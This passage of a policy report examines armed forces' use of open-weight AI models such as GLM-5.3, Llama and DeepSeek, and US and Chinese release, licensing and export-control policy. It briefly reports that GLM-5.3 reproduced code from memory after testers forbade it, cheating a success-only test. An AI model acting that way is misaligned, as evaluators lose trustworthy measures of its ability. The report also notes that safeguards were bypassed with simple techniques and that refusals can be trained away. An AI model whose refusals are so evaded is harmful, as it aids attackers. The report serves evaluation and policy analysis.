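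In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos in 14 percent, AsiaOne reports. Someone with GLM-5.3's weights can keep trying, and if every attempt had an independent 12 percent chance, twenty attempts would produce at least one working attack about 92 percent of the time. The true figure would be lower because attempts on the same flaw aren't independent, and a mistake about the software in one attempt will probably recur in others.

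Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Zhipu, so it has a reason to emphasise the dangers of an open rival, but others found much the same rise in ability. A Japanese government institute judged GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu reports a similar increase and adds that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". The company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The developer, a competitor and two governments' testers all describe the improvement, so there is little reason to doubt it.

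The near-tie with Mythos is less certain, because an attack on a real network involves much more than one exploit. In tests by Irregular, an AI security testing company, GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Irregular also caught GLM-5.3 reproducing code from memory after testers had told it not to, and warned that tests that check only for success can miss such cheating.

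Fasano and colleagues bypassed the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. This matters most for hosted copies, because an army with its own copy can train the model not to refuse. The committees say this costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

### Do open models help defenders more?

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated bug-hunting to be low, assuming that defenders would keep having better tools than attackers. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview gives some support to that assumption. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 appeared. This is good evidence that keeping weights private for a few months can be worthwhile, although defenders still have to fix the flaws they find.

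Defenders outside the selected group had no such advantage. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Zhipu makes this argument for its own release, saying that small security teams and open-source programmers also need strong tools. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, agrees that defenders need better access but worries much more about attackers. He points out that attackers can now run long hacking tasks in private on a model close to the best, while many defenders can't get Mythos at all.

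Another, more sceptical view is that neither model changes very much. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), researchers can already find many of the bugs that models like Mythos find, without using such models. That would reduce the marginal benefit for a military hacking unit with skilled staff. A group with one mediocre programmer would gain much more, because the model would do the skilled part.

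None of this evidence comes from armed forces. It's equally plausible that a small country's cyber defence unit has used GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities in its own network and that a hostile unit has used it to find them in someone else's, but no public record confirms either.

### Why past adoption may be a poor guide

The record of military adoption consists of a question-answering model with doubtful scores, office assistants, training ranges and some ambitious papers. It doesn't show that open weights are harmless, because nearly all of it concerns models much weaker than the ones anyone can download now. Even the latest of the ten known Chinese notices, from July, predates GLM-5.3, which came out in August 2026.

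Models' abilities can also change faster than the public record. Exploit scores doubled in about two months between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Zhipu says it made both from the same base model and that every gain came from further training. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for vulnerabilities with open models. That was reasonable to report then, but it would be a bad basis for a decision about a model from late 2026.

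An army that has adopted a weak model has done some of the work of adopting a strong one. It has bought servers, connected its documents and obtained security approval. Replacing the model may then take only a new file and some testing, if the hardware can run the new model. The office assistant in a 2025 notice probably isn't dangerous, but its network could host a more capable model the following year.

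Laboratory tests of exploits can also overstate the risk, because they don't measure what happens against a well-defended military network, and an army may take years to find a good use for a new tool. Past adoption is useful evidence about the second problem. It shows that armies can buy and install these models fairly easily, but not yet that the models help them win.

### Major powers, smaller states and armed groups

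Outsiders have looked hardest for military use of open-weight models in China, which is probably among the countries where open weights matter least. Chinese companies train models near the frontier, and the PLA can pay or pressure them for private copies, so open weights mainly save it money and time.

A smaller state with no such companies has worse alternatives. It can rent a closed model, but the foreign company that runs it may see the state's requests and can cut off access, as American companies could in a crisis. It can ask an ally for help. It could train its own model, but the $6 million estimate is for a family of models from 2023, and a model that competes with GLM-5.3 would cost far more. With open weights, it can run a model four to seven months behind the best for the price of the servers. The marginal benefit could therefore be large, and whether that is harmful depends on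 how the state uses the model. But the public evidence for such countries is little more than a prototype from a South Korean university.

Armed groups and criminals have even fewer alternatives, but the largest models need expensive hardware. Saxe expects a black market to solve this, with illicit hosts renting out open-weight models as others already sell malware. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) cites a security consultant who said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's refusals, though this shows only interest.

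Within a few days in late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese penetration-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. If the reports are right, this is a case of both use and harm, which is more than anyone has shown for the PLA. It's unclear whether the attacker could have done the same with ordinary hacking software. It's also unclear whether the tool ran on a downloaded copy of the model or used a hosted one, in which case the attacker may not have needed open weights.

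Such groups don't publish tenders or apply for patents, so the methods used to track the PLA's adoption won't work for them. Evidence will mostly come from investigators who examine victims' computers after an attack. They could help a great deal by reporting which model the attacker used, where it ran, and which parts of the attack would have failed without it.

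## How the evidence has been used in decisions on release, licences and export controls

People have cited the PLA's interest in open-weight models in arguments about Meta's licence, American chip exports and American companies' use of Chinese software. The evidence has rarely settled these arguments, and has more often supported positions that companies and officials already had other reasons to hold.

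### Meta's ban on military use

Meta's terms have forbidden military use of its Llama models since Llama 2. When Pomfret and Pang asked about ChatBIT for their story of 1 November 2024, Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, called any PLA use "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Pentagon spokesman John Supple said that open-source models had benefits and drawbacks and that the department would keep monitoring competitors.

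Meta could do little except object. To enforce a licence, a company has to learn that someone has broken it, identify them, and then either cut off their access or win in court. ChatBIT came to light because its developers published a paper, which an army keeping a project secret wouldn't do. Meta can't cut off access to a downloaded model, because there is no account to close and ending the licence doesn't delete the file. Llama's licence sends disputes to California courts, but a foreign army can claim immunity there or fail to appear. A Chinese court is unlikely to order the PLA to delete its software.

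Meta's ban on military use was probably a bigger obstacle for American contractors than for the PLA, because a licence has more effect on organisations that have more to lose by breaking it. Lockheed Martin, for example, has American lawyers, shareholders and government customers, so it could hardly ignore Meta's terms. The ban didn't stop everyone on the American side either. US Army analysts had already fine-tuned Llama 2 for the second version of TRACLM. They may have had Meta's permission or thought the ban didn't cover their research.

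On 4 November, three days after the Reuters story, Meta approved Llama for more than a dozen US agencies and contractors, including Booz Allen Hamilton and Palantir, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024). NDTV's *Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors* (2024) adds that Meta did the same in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

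Meta's plan to make Llama available for defence work must have predated the publicity about ChatBIT. The publicity came on Friday 1 November and Meta's announcement on Monday 4 November, and a weekend is too short to recruit a dozen defence partners. Scale AI also had Defense Llama ready to announce that month. The publicity may still have affected the timing or wording of Meta's announcement.

Meta presented the move as a way to compete with China. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, wrote that American open-source models should "excel and succeed over models from China and elsewhere", NDTV reported. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, saw the announcement partly as an attempt to influence the dispute over whether companies should publish models at all. Clegg's argument doesn't answer the worry that ChatBIT raised, because the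 PLA can also use American open models if they become the world's standard.

The Deccan Herald explained that Meta kept the ban and made exceptions for its partners. Months later, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* still prohibited military uses and espionage. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies and their partners to write in if the licence forbids what they want to do. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the licence which armed forces have permission.

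### What Meta publishes now

Meta's newest open models belong to a different family, Muse. In August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights and can run on a home computer, under the Apache 2.0 licence (Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*). Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that doesn't ban military use, so a PLA unit could install Glimmer without breaking Meta's licence.

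The stronger Muse Spark Open followed in October under Meta's own licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions limits on commercial use but does not mention armed forces. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta has kept its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. Armies therefore can't download Muse Wonder, which protects it from military use far better than any licence clause could.

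By October 2026 an American release also gave the PLA less than it would have in 2023. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that would be ahead of the best Western one without the models just announced by Meta and the start-up Reflection. Even with those two, the best American open models were behind the Chinese leaders. The marginal risk of Muse Spark Open from PLA use is therefore probably small, but Meta didn't make that comparison in its announcement.

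### NTIA's advice to monitor first

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, completed *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) the following July, before ChatBIT made the news.

NTIA considered restricting weights, monitoring them, or simply promoting openness. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restrictions "at this time" and recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the option to restrict some classes of model later. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's admission that the report offered "relatively little insight" into future models.

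The plan was to collect evidence, evaluate it and then act if necessary. Possible actions included limits on access to models, FedScoop reported. But NTIA left most of the indicators for the government to develop:

| What NTIA wanted | Who does it now |
|---|---|
| The lag between an ability appearing in closed models and in open ones | CAISI, Britain's AISI and Epoch AI, with somewhat different methods |
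| Tests of what particular models can do | CAISI and AISI for some leading models, and developers for their own |
| Research on how people use the models | Think tanks, companies and universities, without a common method |
| A portfolio of risk cases, with indicators and thresholds for each | Nobody in public, as far as one can tell |

The biggest gap is the lack of public thresholds for restrictions. Evaluators can report that the lag in hacking ability has fallen to four months, but the government hasn't said publicly whether a lag of four months, or two, would justify a restriction. NTIA's outline also contains no specific measure of adoption by armed forces. CSET, the Jamestown Foundation and Recorded Future have studied military adoption on their own initiative, but they count different things.

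The advice to wait was reasonable in July 2024, when there was little evidence that open weights had caused serious harm. But it depended on someone doing the monitoring and on agreement about what result would change the policy.

### American rules on open weights since 2025

The Biden administration introduced an export control on model weights in January 2025, as part of what became known as the AI diffusion rule. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any open-weight model had used at the time. It exempted all weights that anyone could download and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the moment. News coverage of ChatBIT ten weeks earlier evidently hadn't changed that judgment.

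The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The withdrawal did not directly affect open weights, because the rule had never restricted them.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration encouraged American companies to publish open models, partly because such models might become global standards, and left each release decision to the developer. It also told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep assessing how far rival countries' security establishments had adopted AI. These assessments are the closest thing to the monitoring that release decisions need, but the results are probably classified, so a developer deciding whether to publish a model may never see them.

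American companies can still publish weights without asking the government, as Meta did in October 2026. Congress has been moving towards more support for open models. A bill that advanced in September would promote American ones and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The government has also become a customer for open models. GSA (2025), which handles much federal purchasing, said in September 2025 that it had verified that Llama met federal requirements, and praised the control that open models give agencies over their data. PLA buyers want open-weight models on isolated networks for much the same reason.

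William Hannas, the lead analyst at CSET, doubted in 2024 that restrictions could work. He said in the Reuters story that he didn't see how to keep China "out of the cookie jar", because Chinese and American scientists collaborate too closely. His conclusion is stronger now that Chinese laboratories have released their own open models, which an American restriction wouldn't cover.

### The case for chip controls

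Procurement notices have featured more prominently in the debate over chips. In April 2026 McFaul and Bresnick argued that access to advanced American chips will likely strengthen the PLA. Some of the notices they cite are for the chips themselves, but they also argue, more broadly, that the PLA would get weaker models if China's commercial laboratories had fewer American chips.

The notices can't show how much weaker the models would be, or whether an office assistant built on last year's DeepSeek model would be less useful to a headquarters. McFaul and Bresnick themselves mention that Zhipu reportedly trains on Huawei chips, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba plan to use more domestic chips to run their models. If those plans succeed, American controls will have less effect.

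Open weights strengthen the case for broad chip export controls in one respect. Washington could allow chip sales only to Chinese companies with no military customers. But if such a company publishes its model's weights, the PLA can download them, so vetting the buyer achieves very little. To keep the PLA from benefiting from American chips, Washington would have to limit what civilian laboratories can buy and accept the commercial costs.

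Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said that China doesn't "need Nvidia chips, certainly, or American tech stacks" to build up its military, and that export controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their competition. He's right that the PLA could build a useful chatbot without Nvidia. But his company wants to sell chips to China, and some PLA buyers still ask for American ones.

TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* points out that chip controls also do not prevent distillation. A laboratory short of chips can train its own model on an American model's answers. In September, American security agencies accused six developers of doing this, according to Stan (2026), *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The six include the makers of all four model families that a PLA buyer wanted for software development in May. If the accusation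 is right, the PLA can benefit from closed American models without querying them itself.

This evidence doesn't seem to have decided American policy, and trade and diplomacy evidently mattered more than procurement notices. Jamestown and Reuters reported the PLA's DeepSeek tenders in October 2025, and in December the Trump administration opened a way to license exports of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. McFaul and Bresnick noted that by April 2026 members of Congress had proposed dozens of measures to tighten controls but hadn't passed them. There were also reports that chip restrictions might be part of negotiations between Presidents Trump and Xi.

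### Listing the developers

The United States can also put a developer on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which means American suppliers need a licence to send it goods or technology. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025. The department said that Zhipu's AI research advanced China's military modernisation, but didn't publish the evidence. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

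The latest reported visit to Zhipu by people associated with the PLA's Cyberspace Force was in August 2026, 19 months after Zhipu was added to the Entity List, so it can't have been a reason for the listing. IANS gives no dates for the earlier visits. Zhipu still released GLM-5.3 that August. The Entity List doesn't prevent a company from publishing weights or anyone else from downloading them, though the model might have been better or arrived sooner if Zhipu had had unrestricted access to American chips.

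The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies", which mainly affects listed companies' defence contracts and reputations. In October 2025 the deputy defence secretary told lawmakers that Alibaba belonged on it, and in December Republican lawmakers asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek. A version that included Alibaba appeared on a government website in February 2026, but the Pentagon withdrew it the same day. Alibaba denied being a military company or taking part in military-civil fusion.

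A procurement notice that names Qwen or DeepSeek is poor evidence for putting the model's developer on an export control list, because the developer may not know about the buyer. The reported visits to Zhipu are better evidence, and a contract to install the model would be much better.

The House Select Committee on China cited another kind of military link in its April 2025 report on DeepSeek. It found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government had designated a Chinese military company. Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'* reports that the committee recommended limiting exports of AI models to China and banning federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models. The finding is a good reason to keep government work off DeepSeek's app. It doesn't apply to someone who runs the downloaded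 weights on their own server, and it doesn't show that the PLA used the model.

### What the House committees recommended

The November 2026 report by the same committee and the House Homeland Security Committee puts more emphasis on open weights. In House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the chairmen say they also examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones. Smalley counted 12 recommendations, which include:

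- an American initiative to build open-weight models
- a standard for disclosing where a model comes from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the components of a product
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure
- systematic testing of Chinese models

The military evidence is secondary here. The fact that PLA buyers ask for the same model families as American companies does not by itself put Airbnb at risk when it runs Qwen on American servers, since armies and companies also use the same spreadsheet software. The visits to Zhipu are more relevant because they might mean that a military intelligence unit could influence what goes into a model. But the committees have only moderate confidence that the visits indicate a channel, and they did not say publicly what the visitors discussed.

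The chairmen's main argument is about dependence on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee compares these models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. The chairmen say a model would be harder to trace than a radio on a tower. That is true, but replacing a model could be much cheaper, since a company with well-designed software can often load a different one without new hardware.

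Airbnb and DoorDash both told the investigators that they have no commercial relationship with the Chinese developers, IANS reported. Their reply addresses the concern about sending money or data to China, but not the concern that a model might have hidden weaknesses. Testing is the better response to the second concern.

None of the recommendations described in the news coverage would stop the PLA from using a Chinese model. The disclosure standard might help people who track military use, at least in the United States, because requiring contractors to name their base models would answer questions that EdgeRunner's announcements leave open. PLA contractors would not have to comply. By the first week of December, it was still unclear whether Congress or the White House would adopt any of the proposals.

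In 2024 critics of Meta used ChatBIT to argue that American companies should be more careful about publishing weights. Two years later, congressional Republicans cited the PLA's interest in Chinese models in a report calling for more American open weights. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* describes the same campaign for cheap American alternatives. The change makes sense because the PLA no longer needed American open models by then. But new American releases will also be available to every other army, which has received little public discussion.

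### Beijing's possible limits

China may restrict overseas access to its own models. Potkin (2026), in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, reported for Reuters that Chinese authorities had spent a month discussing limits with leading technology firms. The limits could cover unreleased models. The Ministry of Commerce held the meetings, which included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). The Straits Times (2026) adds that officials also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and that American models such as Mythos had increased their concern.

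The reports rely on three unnamed people and describe talks rather than a decision. Releases continued afterwards. Moonshot released Kimi K3 nine days after the Reuters story, and Zhipu, which had attended the meetings, published GLM-5.3 in August.

If Beijing imposes limits, the PLA will presumably keep its access. Foreign armed forces would keep the models they had already downloaded but would not get new ones, and smaller states without their own developers would lose the most. The limits would do more to slow the spread of military AI to those states than any American proposal discussed here.

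Withholding model weights would also make Chinese procurement notices more informative. A PLA unit can now use Qwen without Alibaba's knowledge. If Alibaba stopped publishing the weights of its best model and a PLA unit then received that model, someone at Alibaba would almost certainly have supplied it.

### What developers test before a release

OpenAI ran one of the more demanding tests of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger of the two models to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, because anyone who downloaded the weights could try the same. They concluded that even this version stayed below the company's "high" risk threshold in both fields and added little to what other open-weight models could already do.

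The test is relevant to armed forces because some of them hack, and they are among the few users who could match OpenAI's skill at fine-tuning. But it didn't measure whether the model would help a headquarters plan an attack, sort intercepted messages or write propaganda. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, so it had no obvious reason to count a staff officer's use of gpt-oss as a harm. Within months of the release of gpt-oss, EdgeRunner was adapting the smaller model for American soldiers.

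Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training and tested it against the "most severe risks" in its own framework, and that the model met the thresholds for release. Its announcement doesn't give the results or mention armed forces. Zhipu's safety work on GLM-5.3 concentrated on hacking. Similarly, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks the makers of the most capable ones to assess the risks of mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The AI Act excludes systems that are only for military use.

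There are good reasons for the gap. Developers can agree that nobody should build a biological weapon, but not on whether an army should translate documents faster, because that depends on the army. A developer also can't make a downloaded model work for Ukraine but not for Russia. But it could measure how much a new model improves on the best one already available for download, using tasks suggested by the published notices, such as summarising foreign-language reports or turning an order into instructions for a group of drones. If the new model does no better, releasing it changes little for armed forces. If it does much better, the developer and its government at least know what capability they would be releasing.

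### What a release decision would need, and by when

Published weights cannot be recalled, unlike an export rule or a company's listing, which a government can reverse. Information can therefore help with a decision to release weights only if it is available before publication.

| Information | When it is needed | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold for delaying or withholding the weights | Before anyone sees the test results | The developer, ideally with its government |
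| Which armed forces and groups want such a model and have no good substitute | During training, with regular updates | Procurement researchers and intelligence agencies |
| What the new model adds on military tasks | After training, before the weights go out | The developer, or testers such as CAISI and AISI |
| What armies and attackers did with the previous model | Before the successor's release | Researchers, hosting companies and investigators of cyberattacks |

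Monitoring is currently too slow to inform decisions about releasing a particular model. McFaul and Bresnick described the March 2025 cyber range notice 13 months after it appeared, while Zhipu released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2. Evidence of how armies use a model will nearly always come after its release, so in practice it can only inform decisions about later models.

A developer can release a model in stages by offering it through its own servers for a few months, watching for misuse, giving selected defenders early access, and then publishing the weights. The developer probably won't spot a careful military user in its logs, but the delay gives testers and defenders time to work before the release becomes irreversible.

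Delaying a model's release keeps its advantage from armies only until a rival releases a comparable model they can download. If the model is two months ahead of the best one already available to them, the delay is useful for about two months. A two-week comparison on military tasks could inform that decision, but a year-long procurement study would finish too late.
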